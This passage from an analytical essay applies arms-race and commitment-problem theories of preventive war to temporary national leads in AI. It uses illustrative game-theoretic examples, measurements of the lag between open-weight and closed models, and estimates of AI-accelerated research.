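All these studies covered only countries already in a dispute, so they would miss any arms race that deterred a rival from starting one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore identified arms races among pairs of strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. Pairs in an arms race had more disputes and more wars than other pairs, whereas they should have had fewer disputes if arming deterred attack.

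Recent work on military spending in general is less alarming. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) used data on 161 countries over 75 years and found that higher spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run. Ten years after a 12 percent rise in spending, conflict was about 2 percent less likely than usual, a drop of only about half a percentage point, since the countries were in conflict 26 percent of the time. Most of those conflicts were civil wars. For direct conflict between pairs of states, they found no significant effect. They measured each pair's combined spending, which rises even if only one country is arming, so this result is weak evidence about arms races.

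On balance, this evidence suggests that mutual arming among rivals goes with a higher risk of war, though much less reliably than Wallace first reported. None of these studies compares qualitative with quantitative races. Indexes built on arms spending can't easily do so because, as Huntington pointed out, a government can pay for new weapons by retiring old ones. Two states that replaced their fleets every few years on constant budgets would be in an intense qualitative race, but an index like Wallace's would record no race. Some of the peaceful disputes in Wallace's "no race" group might therefore be evidence for Huntington, but nobody could tell without checking what kinds of weapon each side was building. The same indexes would also miss most competition in AI, because much of the money comes from companies and doesn't appear in defence budgets.

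### Whether the rivalry explains both

Arms races and wars could go together even if neither caused the other, because a government that has quarrelled with its neighbour for decades has reasons to both arm and fight. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample by asking for tests of whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. The study by Gibler and colleagues is a partial answer, since it compared rivals with other rivals and used a statistical model meant to account for hostility that might produce both arms races and wars.

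But rivals differ in how much they have to fight about. Rider (2013), in *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races*, asked why governments enter arms races when the waste should make both sides prefer to settle their disagreement beforehand. He argued that each government is uncertain about the other, and a race reveals information. He found that races were most likely where the stakes were salient. States are also readiest to go to war over such disputes, so the racing pairs may have been more prone to war before they began racing.

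The British-American strategist Colin Gray doubted that arms races were a separate thing to study. Gray (1982) observed in *Understanding the Arms Race* that countries rarely fight an enemy they recognised only at the last moment, so one should expect armaments to grow before many wars. He also thought that the image of two swordsmen thrusting and parrying did not fit the Soviet Union, because its weapons programmes followed five-year plans and its own bureaucratic habits. To that extent, the Soviet build-up was not part of an arms race by Huntington's definition.

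Charles Glaser objected in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004) that a state's security environment may make arming its best option, even after accounting for the war it might provoke. If a stronger neighbour is preparing to invade, for example, arming may prompt it to attack sooner, but not arming may let it conquer the state whenever it chooses. A historian would record an arms race followed by a war, but the state might have been no safer without the race.

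Glaser blames the races in which a state arms although its situation does not call for it, because these reduce the state's own security and make war unnecessarily likely. He examined major build-ups of the twentieth century, including the German fleet before 1914 and the American nuclear arsenal, and judged that most of the states had armed unwisely. His cases therefore do not clear arms races of blame, since governments often make a bad environment worse.

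His distinction also differs from Huntington's, because an unwise build-up can consist of new weapons or more of the old ones. If Germany had no need to challenge Britain at sea, for example, the challenge was a mistake before the first dreadnought was built, and building better battleships did not correct it. On this account, whether either state needs to race matters more than whether the race is qualitative.

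### Giving up or catching up

Huntington's argument also depends on what a state does when it falls behind in a new technology. He expected each new weapon to give the state another chance to catch up, but the state will take that chance only if it thinks the chance is worth the effort. In 1999, the political scientist Vally Koubi modelled military technology races in which each state's effort depends on its position in the race. A simplified example, separate from her model, shows why position matters.

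Two rival states compete hardest when they are close. Suppose a crash research programme costs 10 units, and catching up with the rival is worth 100. The programme is worthwhile if it raises the chance of catching up by more than 10 percentage points. It might add 30 points for a state one step behind, which should go ahead, but only 5 for a state three steps behind, which should give up. The leading state can then relax too, since extra effort gains it little once its rival has dropped out.

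The answer depends on the stakes. If catching up were worth 1,000 units, an extra 5 percentage points of probability would be worth 50, and even the state three steps behind should keep trying. States should be slower than companies to give up, because a state that loses an arms race can't move away from its rival the way a company that loses a patent race can move to another market. They should give up soonest when second place is tolerable. France could give up the ironclad race in the 1860s because losing meant returning to a ratio of naval strength it had lived with for a century. Huntington likewise wrote that a state may accept defeat in a race if its vital interests are safe.

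The Soviet Union had more at stake and did not give up. According to Jennings, the United States began cutting its bombers in 1963 and stopped adding to its long-range missiles in 1967, while the Soviet Union kept building and passed it in total numbers in 1970. The Soviet Union was still behind in quality in 1974. The American slowdown and continued Soviet building narrowed the gap without a war.

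The example leaves out a third choice, which is to use force. Force becomes more tempting as a state's chance of catching up through research shrinks, which would happen if its rival's lead compounded.

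## How a temporary lead changes the decision to fight

A state that can't catch up through research may turn to force, and so may a state that is about to lose its lead. But war destroys things, so there should nearly always be a peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the first would win a war 60 percent of the time, and each would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever won. The first can expect 50 from a war and the second 30, so any peaceful division that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both. The puzzle is why governments sometimes fail to agree on such a division.

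Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons for war. One is that governments conceal their strength and bluff about their resolve, so each may misjudge what the other will accept. The other is the commitment problem. Both sides may know all the relevant facts and prefer a deal to war, but one of them will later be strong enough to break the deal and will gain by doing so, and no court or police force can hold it to its word. Expected changes in power cause wars mainly through the commitment problem.

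### Why a rising state's promises fail

Fearon's model has an endless series of periods. In each one, the rising state demands a share of the stake, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole stake from then on. The rising state would win a war with probability p1 in the first period and with a higher probability, p2, from the second period onwards. It can demand more once it is stronger, because the declining state is then less likely to win a war.

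The rising state would gladly promise now to ask for less later, since it does not want a war while it is weak. But it would gain by breaking the promise as soon as it was strong, and its rival knows this. The most it can offer without asking for trust is the whole stake for the one period before its power grows. The declining state attacks despite this offer if

d × p2 − p1 > c × (1 − d)²

where c is its cost of fighting and d is the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period.

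The cost has surprisingly little effect in this formula. If d is 0.99, the right-hand side is the cost divided by 10,000. This is because the rising state makes all the demands, and once it is strong, it will demand everything its rival would give up to avoid a war. The declining state therefore loses roughly the same amount whether it suffers the damage of a war now or makes concessions later.

In this model, a declining state may fight even if it is certain that nobody will ever attack it, because it fears the peace it will have to accept when its rival is stronger. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that dominated the Gulf's oil could have driven hard bargains with countries that needed the oil. He also applies the argument to 1914, when German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a bolder policy in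 the Balkans and so endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia had reason to promise restraint, but a stronger Russia could have pursued the bolder policy anyway, and Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with it. Fearon thinks this motive made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, though he does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

A government facing a rival's lead in AI could reason in the same way. Even if it doubted that the rival would ever attack, it might expect to lose every later dispute over trade or territory. Patell and Guest add that a promise made now would have to bind a state that had since become much more powerful. For example, a financial penalty that looks severe now might be trivial to a country that AI had made enormously richer.

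Fearon mentions that a rising state can give up some of the sources of its new strength so that its rival no longer has a reason to attack. European powers sometimes did this in the age of balance-of-power politics, when a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too. A state ahead in AI could similarly share models or computing power, although it would lose some of the advantage it had raced for.

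### How large and how fast a shift has to be

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same commitment problem in models of coups, civil wars and preventive wars, and worked out a general condition for it. If the stake is again 100 and each of two states could secure 40 by fighting, war would destroy the remaining 20, which peace would save. If the first state will soon be able to secure 65, it will then accept no less, leaving at most 35 for the second. Leaving aside what it might receive in the meantime, the second state does better to fight now for 40. If the first state were only going to reach 55, the second could expect up to 45 and the two could make a deal. War therefore follows when the increase in what one side can secure by force (25 here) exceeds what peace would save (20).

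Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, expressed the condition for preventive war as a change in the chance of winning. If both states are very patient and war permanently destroys a fraction L of the stake, the declining state fights when

shift × (1 − L) > L

If war destroys 5 percent of the stake, a shift of slightly more than 5 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to make preventive war worthwhile. If it destroys 20 percent, the shift must exceed 25 points. If it destroys half, the shift would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. This fits Fearon's later view that nuclear weapons would keep great powers from fighting each other over AGI.

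The shift must also be fast, because the condition compares the losses from war with the change in power over a single period. A state whose chance of winning falls by one percentage point a year can accept a deal this year and still fight on nearly the same terms next year. Powell suspected that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause wars in this way. AI could be an exception if a breakthrough reached the armed forces quickly.

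Powell also examined cases in which a small gain, such as a mountain pass, produces a sudden jump in power. Two states bargaining over open country can adjust the border bit by bit without fighting, because each concession changes the military balance only slightly. Conceding a mountain pass may change the balance so much that its owner prefers to fight. When war destroys part of the stake, the jump must be about as large as the shift in the formula above to cause a war. An AI capability that was useless below some threshold and overwhelming above it would resemble the pass, while steadily improving AI would be more like open country.

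Krainin (2015) showed that slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war if they persist. In an invented example, a state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today, and the chance will fall by one point a month for 40 months, to 10 percent. Each side would lose the equivalent of 5 percent of the stake by fighting, and a benefit loses 1 percent of its value for each month of delay. The state's loss in any one month is far smaller than its loss from fighting, but the monthly losses add up. If the state fights now, it can expect 0.45 of the stake. If it waits, the best it can do is to receive the entire stake for 40 months, which is worth 0.33, and then whatever its much stronger rival would leave it, which is worth another 0.10. The total of 0.43 is less than 0.45, so the state does better by fighting now even if its rival would concede the entire stake for 40 months.

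Krainin also finds that a shift in power may cause war only after a delay. A government that foresees a decline beginning in five years has little reason to fight this year, but may fight when the decline is close. Early peace in a period of changing power is therefore weak evidence that the period will end peacefully. His result also matters for Huntington's description of the arms race as a series of short dashes. If the same state wins most of them and keeps a little of what it gains each time, its rival faces a slow and persistent decline, even though no single lead lasts long.

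In the basic models of preventive war by Fearon and Powell, power shifts once and does not shift back. With a temporary lead, the balance later returns to roughly its old position, which changes the calculation for both sides.

### The state behind

The following example is original, and its numbers are assumptions, not estimates. Two states divide a stake worth 1, which represents everything they will ever dispute. Each normally gets a share of s = 0.5. Both discount the future by a factor of d = 0.99 a month, so a benefit that comes a year late loses about 11 percent of its value. One state is about to gain a lead of n months, during which the state behind expects to get nothing. After that, the state behind returns to its normal share unless its rival has converted the lead into a permanent advantage, which happens with probability q. If that happens, the state behind gets nothing from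 then on.

If the state behind attacks before the lead takes effect, the two sides are still equal in strength, so it can expect 0.5 minus its cost of war, c. It strikes first only if

0.5 − c > (1 − q) × d^n × s

The right-hand side is the value of waiting. For a seven-month lead that will certainly end, this value is 0.466, so the state loses only about 0.034 of the stake by waiting. The next table gives the chance of conversion above which the state would strike.

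| Cost of war, c | 3-month lead | 7-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% | 3% | Strikes at any q | Strikes at any q |
| 0.10 | 18% | 14% | 10% | Strikes at any q |
| 0.20 | 38% | 36% | 32% | 24% |

If conversion is impossible (q = 0), a state with c = 0.05 would strike only if the lead exceeded about 10 months, and a state with c = 0.20 only if it exceeded about 51 months. More patient governments would tolerate longer leads. With d = 0.995, these thresholds roughly double, to 21 and 102 months.

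With the original numbers, one more month of lead harms the trailing state about as much as one more percentage point of q. A seven-month lead that is sure to end is therefore about as bad as a 7 percent chance of permanent defeat. Since estimates of q could plausibly differ by tens of percentage points, a government's estimate of q would matter much more than whether the lead was five months or nine.

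The chance that a war goes nuclear could account for most of c. Suppose a nuclear war would do a state harm worth ten times what is in dispute. A 2 percent chance that a strike leads to one then adds 0.20 to c, and a 0.5 percent chance adds 0.05. If c reaches 0.5, the state never strikes, whatever it believes about q. Deniable sabotage could have a much lower c than an open attack, so a modest fear of conversion might justify it.

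Some writers give reasons to think that q is high. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a way to speed up all later military innovation. They suggest that its sole owner might overwhelm rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. A government that took this literally would set q well above 36 percent. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war. It calls such a war pre-emptive, though the war it describes is preventive.

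Rendall and colleagues expect politicians to be more complacent. With no experience of superintelligence, politicians may dismiss it as science fiction, which in the example means acting as if q were close to zero. The same complacency could lead them to neglect the danger of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues think preventive action would become more likely if the rival's best systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A government might then raise its estimate of q from almost nothing to more than a third within weeks, with little time to check the new estimate.

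The assumption that the state behind gets nothing during the lead is harsh. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race in which the second country also benefits, because it adopts the technology after the first develops it. The model has no option of war, but the same idea applies here. If the state behind received 0.4 instead of nothing during a seven-month lead, then at c = 0.05 it would strike only if q exceeded 9 percent, rather than 3 percent. With q = 0, it would strike only if the lead lasted more than about 69 months, rather than 10.

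The state about to gain the lead could also compensate the state behind in advance. Handing over half of the stake for seven months, a limited amount, would fully make up for seven months of getting nothing later, and the state behind would not have to trust any promise about the future. This works only to the extent that the lead is temporary, because nothing handed over in a few months can make up for a large permanent loss. In Fearon's terms, a short lead leaves a commitment problem mainly through the possibility of conversion.

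The state behind has an even chance of winning a war only before its rival can use the lead. If it waits until the rival would win nine times out of ten, its expected payoff from war is only 0.1 minus the costs. With c = 0.05 and seven months of lead still to come, it would strike only if q exceeded 89 percent, and if c were 0.1 or more it would never strike. A government that wants to prevent a lead would therefore have to act while the evidence for that lead was still weak.

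### The state ahead

Powell's general theory applies more directly to the state with the temporary lead. An actor who is strong for a short time has a reason to use that strength while it lasts, because the other side will stop making concessions once the balance changes back. Many of his examples come from domestic politics. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a poor majority governs a country, and a rich elite finds a coup worthwhile only during an economic crisis. The majority would like to prevent the coup by promising years of low taxes. But normal times will probably return soon, and once the threat is gone, the majority will have no reason to keep its promise. The elite therefore launches the coup during the crisis. In Fearon's work on civil wars, rebels fight a temporarily weak government for the same reason.

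A temporarily strong actor can also lock in its gains peacefully. Parties that expect to lose office soon have a reason to make their policies hard to overturn, even if this also makes the policies harder to adapt. The political scientist Rui de Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives in American states were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items of spending, when they were politically weak. Powell considers the direct evidence for his mechanism strongest in this area. Legislatures are a poor guide to how often states go to war, but a government with a short lead in AI would have the same reason to try to lock in its gains.

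Suppose, in the example, that the lead has begun and has n months left. The state ahead takes the whole stake until the lead ends and half of it afterwards, so waiting is worth 1 − s × d^n. If it fights now, it has a 0.9 chance of winning and pays a cost of k. It fights if

0.9 − k > 1 − s × d^n

With 7 months left, it fights if k is below about 0.37. With 51 months left, it fights only if k is below 0.20, because peace stays profitable for longer. The table also includes results for two lower chances of winning.

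| Chance of winning now | Highest k with 7 months left | Highest k with 24 months left | Highest k with 51 months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.09 | Never fights |
| 0.55 | 0.02 | Never fights | Never fights |

In this example, a state that expected its lead to last forever would not fight, since it would already have everything it could win. The state behind would then have its strongest reason to fight. If the lead is temporary, the state behind has less reason to fight and the state ahead has more.

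The trailing state can't remove this temptation by making concessions during the lead, because the example already assumes that it gives up everything in those months. It would have to promise further concessions after it had caught up, when it would no longer have a reason to make them. This is Fearon's commitment problem with the roles reversed, since the trailing state is now the rising power.

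The chance of winning affects the decision to fight more than the time left in the lead does. Armies are slow to adopt new technology, so a six-month lead in AI models may at first raise that chance very little. With only a 55% chance of winning, a state with seven months of its lead left would fight only if its losses from war were less than about 2% of the value of what is at stake. A state is most tempted to fight when its lead is both short and militarily large, but outside cyber warfare a short lead may well end before it gives a large military advantage.

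The state ahead is most tempted to fight near the end of its lead if the advantage disappears suddenly, and in the first weeks if it shrinks steadily. If the state keeps its 0.9 chance of winning until the day its rival catches up, the highest cost it would accept rises towards 0.40 as that day approaches. If its chance instead falls evenly from 0.9 to 0.5 over the seven months, the highest cost it would accept is 0.37 at the start but only about 0.16 with three months left.

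Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar ranking by a different method, applying political conditions that affect the risk of preventive war to three scenarios. They judged war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely to be started by the state ahead to preserve its monopoly on AGI than by a rival to prevent one. Their agreement with the example gives its logic some support, though neither is based on an observed war over AI.

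### How each motive strengthens the other

So far q has been fixed, but it depends partly on what the leading state is expected to do. A lead can become permanent because it compounds, or because the leading state attacks or disarms its rival before the lead ends. Such an attack or disarmament becomes more likely as the temptation just described grows, so expecting a lead to end soon can raise q.

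Suppose the state behind is certain that the lead will not compound and fears only that its rival will attack during the seven months, with a 0.9 chance of success. At c = 0.05, it prefers to strike first if it thinks the chance of such an attack is above about 4 percent. At c = 0.20, the threshold is about 40 percent. These figures leave out the damage the later war would do to it, which would lower them somewhat. A little suspicion could therefore cancel the calming effect of a short lead when the state expects war to do little damage, but the effect would persist despite much more suspicion when it expects heavy damage.

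The leading state may in turn fear an attack before its lead takes effect. Peace is then worth less to it, and it has more reason to hide its progress, rush, or strike first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models the United States and China in a series of related games. In the simplest game, both countries would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but sabotage is the better choice for each country whatever the other does. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike made the competition less stable.

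Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, described a similar spiral in 1960, which he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Each side might attack only because it feared that the other was about to attack for the same reason. Fearon notes that Powell disputed whether rational adversaries could get into such a spiral. The feedback over an AI lead has a firmer basis than Schelling's spiral, because the approaching end of the lead gives the state ahead a motive to attack even if it feels perfectly safe. Fear adds to that motive.

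An advantage in striking first would make matters worse. Powell showed that it creates the same type of commitment problem over a shorter time. A state that keeps negotiating accepts a sudden loss of power because it gives its opponent the chance to attack first. If war would destroy 10 percent of the stake and both sides are patient, no peaceful division is safe once a state's chance of winning is about 11 percentage points higher when it attacks than when it is attacked. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have caused wars by themselves, since the leaders of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks these advantages reduce the range of deals that both sides can trust, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

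Large losses from war can stop the feedback before it starts. In the example, a state with a 0.9 chance of winning is never tempted to attack if those losses, k, are above 0.40, however little time it has left. If its rival knows this, the fear of attack adds nothing to q. Nuclear retaliation could easily push the losses from open war above that level. The threat of retaliation would do less to discourage covert sabotage, so the state that is behind could rule out invasion and still expect conversion.

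### What the example leaves out

In the example, one war settles everything, but an attack on an AI project might only delay it. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the standard models explain why a declining state does not trust its rival's promises, but not how fighting solves the problem. If the rival survives and can rise again, the attacker may soon face the same choice.

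A delay is worth much less than a decisive victory. Suppose a strike postpones a seven-month lead by a year and changes nothing else. With q = 0, the state that is behind would gain only about 0.004 of the stake, so the strike would be worthwhile only if that state lost almost nothing by attacking. Even with q = 0.36, the gain would be about 0.023, far below the losses of 0.20 that a decisive strike could justify. But if the state that is behind kept working during that year, it might catch up, and the lead would never occur. A short lead makes this easier, because setting the rival back seven months would be enough. Whether the attacker caught up would then depend on whether the rival retaliated against the attacker's own AI projects. Levy points out that even a limited shift in power can prompt a limited preventive strike, so governments may consider striking even if they don't expect a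 decisive victory.

Both states in the example also know the length of the lead, the losses a war would bring and each other's motives, but real governments would have to guess at most of these. And the example has only one lead. A state that expected to be ahead in the next round would have more reason to wait, as Huntington hoped, while one that expected to keep losing would be closer to Krainin's case.

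Powell describes another motive for war: a state may be able to deter its rival year after year, but at such a cost that one war to remove the threat looks cheaper. President Eisenhower raised this worry in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He wrote that if the United States had to keep up its lead over the Soviet Union indefinitely, the cost might drive it to war or to some form of dictatorship. He thought the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. An endless AI race could produce the same motive even if neither side ever gained much of a lead. The motive would be weaker if most of the spending also paid for useful civilian technology.

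Leaders' interests may also differ from their country's. In another of Powell's models, the faction in power chooses war because victory would help it stay in office, although a settlement would be better for the country as a whole. Such a government could attack over a lead too short to make war worthwhile for the country. A leader who expected to lose office after a failed attack might also hold back when attacking was in the country's interest.

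These theories are hard to test against past wars. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a test needs to measure how leaders expected the balance of power to change, but statistics show only how it actually changed. The same difficulty applies to q, which is a belief held by a few people in a rival government.

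## How fast AI leads fade and what would make one grow

Recent comparisons put the best open-weight AI models roughly three to ten months behind the best closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run it. A closed model runs only on computers its developer controls. The leading open-weight models come from China and the leading closed ones from the United States, so the gap is also a rough measure of the US lead over China.

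### Measuring the gap

Researchers express a gap in months by counting the time between a closed model first reaching a certain test score and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for individual models. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and averages the lag over many months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person.

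Other comparisons are narrower. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI tracks the same skills in its series *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

| Source | Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
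| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), 177 days for Ergo (United States) |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
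| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The lag is longest on private benchmarks, probably because developers can prepare their models for the questions on public ones. If so, public benchmarks make lagging models look closer to the leaders than they are.

The gap between open and closed models also differs somewhat from the gap between China and the United States. Ergo, made by the American company Amazon, was further behind than Kimi. A Chinese company might keep its best model closed, in which case China would be closer than the table suggests. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly for 2023 to 2025 and found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to fourteen months.

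The American lead can also change quickly when a new model comes out. On 1 September 2026 it was 5 points on Epoch AI's index, compared with an average of 8, and Mozilla observes that it resets with every release cycle. A government that checked the scores just after a Chinese release would see a smaller American lead than a government that checked just after an American release.

A model that trails the best ones can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. A state six months behind in hacking could do a good deal of damage if the state ahead tried to exploit its lead.

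All these figures cover only publicly available models. Companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, so the real lead also depends on how long each side holds its models back. If the public gap is three months, and American companies hold models back for four months while Chinese companies do so for one, the real American lead is six months. The public gap would be accurate if both sides held models back for equally long.

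Outsiders can also miss a change in the rate of AI progress when a company has unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's internal models show a sustained acceleration, but someone who looked only at its public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old rate.

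### How a rival catches up

A state that is behind can learn what the leader has already discovered, which is usually easier than discovering it independently. Some of this knowledge is public, and even knowing that an approach works helps a rival decide where to look. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems step by step before answering. OpenAI kept its training method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later and published its own method. The gap between open and closed models was smallest around that time.

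American companies now guard such knowledge more closely. Anthropic let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, study its research from the inside for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently thought that even a description of its progress could help competitors catch up.

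Espionage can close a gap suddenly. A government that steals a model's files gains the leader's current abilities, provided it has enough chips to run the model. But if it steals only the finished model, the gap reopens as soon as the leader trains a better one. Stolen methods are more useful in the long run because the government can build on them.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, including things nobody wrote down, such as which promising experiments failed. Yao Shunyu, for instance, worked at OpenAI before he became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent in December 2025.

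In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires only access to the service that the stronger model's owner sells, not stolen files. How much distillation has helped China is disputed. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an unnamed American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

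Distillation can help a model nearly match the one it copies but not surpass it, and nobody can distil a model they can't use. A company could therefore protect its lead by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the customers whose payments help buy its next chips.

### Huntington's conditions in AI

Huntington expected rivals to make the same inventions at about the same time, and in AI they largely have. A gap of three to ten months is short compared with the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic tests. But Huntington had in mind scientists who reached the same answer separately, whereas AI developers catch up partly by copying. The leader could therefore lengthen the gap by publishing less, guarding its files better and selling less access.

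His second condition was slow production, and here AI differs more from the weapons of the 1950s. Training a large model takes months, but its owner can copy the finished model at almost no cost. Computing power limits how much work the copies can do, but that limit can be high because the chips that trained the model can then run it.

A rough calculation shows how quickly a new AI model could be put to work on a large scale. AI models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one. Suppose a data centre trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days. If it ran the finished model as efficiently as it trained it, it could produce a trillion tokens a day. Running a model usually makes poorer use of the chips, so suppose it produces only a fifth of that, or 200 billion. If an AI agent doing research full time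 needs 2 million tokens a day, the data centre could run 100,000 agents within days of finishing the model. These numbers are invented for illustration. By comparison, a new type of battleship or missile took years to enter service in quantity.

Slow production also gave rivals time to hear about a new weapon and respond. A company can use a new AI model internally without telling anyone, so its rivals may not learn about the model until it goes on sale.

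AI developers could put a new model to work on its successor immediately, because they already have the chips, data and staff. Most military uses of AI would still have to wait for factories and armies.

Huntington's third condition is that each new weapon gives both sides a fresh start. In AI, this holds only for the models, because data centres keep their value when a new model replaces an old one. A state with twice its rival's computing power therefore still has twice as much when the next round of development begins.

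### When the gap grows

Whether a gap grows depends on two opposing effects. AI that helps with research lets the leader move faster, while copying lets the rival catch up. Let x be the leader's score on some index of ability and y the rival's. Both make steady progress of v points a month, and each gains a further a points a month for every point it already has, because better AI is more help with research. The rival also gains b points a month for every point it is behind, because there is more to copy. Their monthly progress is then

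leader: v + a × x

rival: v + a × y + b × (x − y)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

monthly change in the gap = (a − b) × gap

If b is 0.15, the rival makes up 15 percent of the gap each month through copying. With a = 0.05, the gap shrinks by about 10 percent a month and halves in about 7 months. With a = 0.20, it grows by about 5 percent a month and doubles in about 14 months. After a year, an 8-point gap would be 2.4 points in the first case and 14.6 in the second.

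These values are only illustrative, and the real gap has done neither. Epoch AI earlier measured an average gap of 7 points between open and closed models, and its figure for 2026 was 8 points. The gap has probably persisted because the leading companies have other advantages, such as more chips, which keep reopening it as their rivals catch up.

Suppose these advantages add 0.8 points to the gap every month. If a is smaller than b, the gap settles at 0.8 / (b − a). With a = 0.05 and b = 0.15, that is 8 points. If a rose to 0.10, the gap would settle at 16 points, and if it rose to 0.14, at 80. So even feedback that is weaker than catch-up could make the leader far stronger relative to its rival. If a reached 0.15, the gap would keep growing.

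### Shorter leads that matter more

The gap in ability between two states can grow without the lead getting longer. If one state follows exactly the same path as the other seven months later, the lead stays at seven months even as progress speeds up. The gap in ability grows because more progress happens in those seven months.

Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months and that open-weight models lag by 4.4 months. Closed models can therefore complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. If the lag stayed the same, faster progress would raise that ratio to about 3 with a doubling time of 2.75 months, and to 16 with a doubling time of 1.1 months. But Mozilla also estimates that open-weight models are improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close in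 about 11 months.

In the equations above, copying shortens the lead in months even while the gap in points grows. At each level, the rival gets the same help from AI that the leader had there, and it can also copy the leader, so it reaches the next level faster than the leader did. A lead can therefore become shorter and more decisive at the same time, and that is when the state ahead is most tempted to fight.

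For the lead to grow in months too, the leader needs something that its rival will still lack when it reaches the same level. The leader might use the income from its models to buy more chips than the rival can. Once its AI can do most of the research, it might also decide that it no longer needs to sell access and stop doing so, which would make distillation impossible.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

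The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

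Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

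METR guessed, but was very unsure, that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic reported early signs that it might soon.

These figures allow a crude estimate of a, the strength of the feedback. If Anthropic's pace rose steadily with the ability of its models, and it made 1.9 years of progress at the old rate in one year, a would be about 0.10 a month, with a confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.15. Counting only the 80 percent of the speedup that METR attributed to AI lowers the central estimate to about 0.08. If b were 0.15, copying would still outweigh feedback except at the top of that range. But nobody has measured b, and it could fall if companies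 became more secretive. The estimate suggests only that feedback is now strong enough for the rate of catch-up to matter a great deal.

Progress can also accelerate for reasons that do not compound. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, though perhaps not on tasks whose answers are hard to check. That acceleration came from a new method, which rivals copied within months. METR likewise thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

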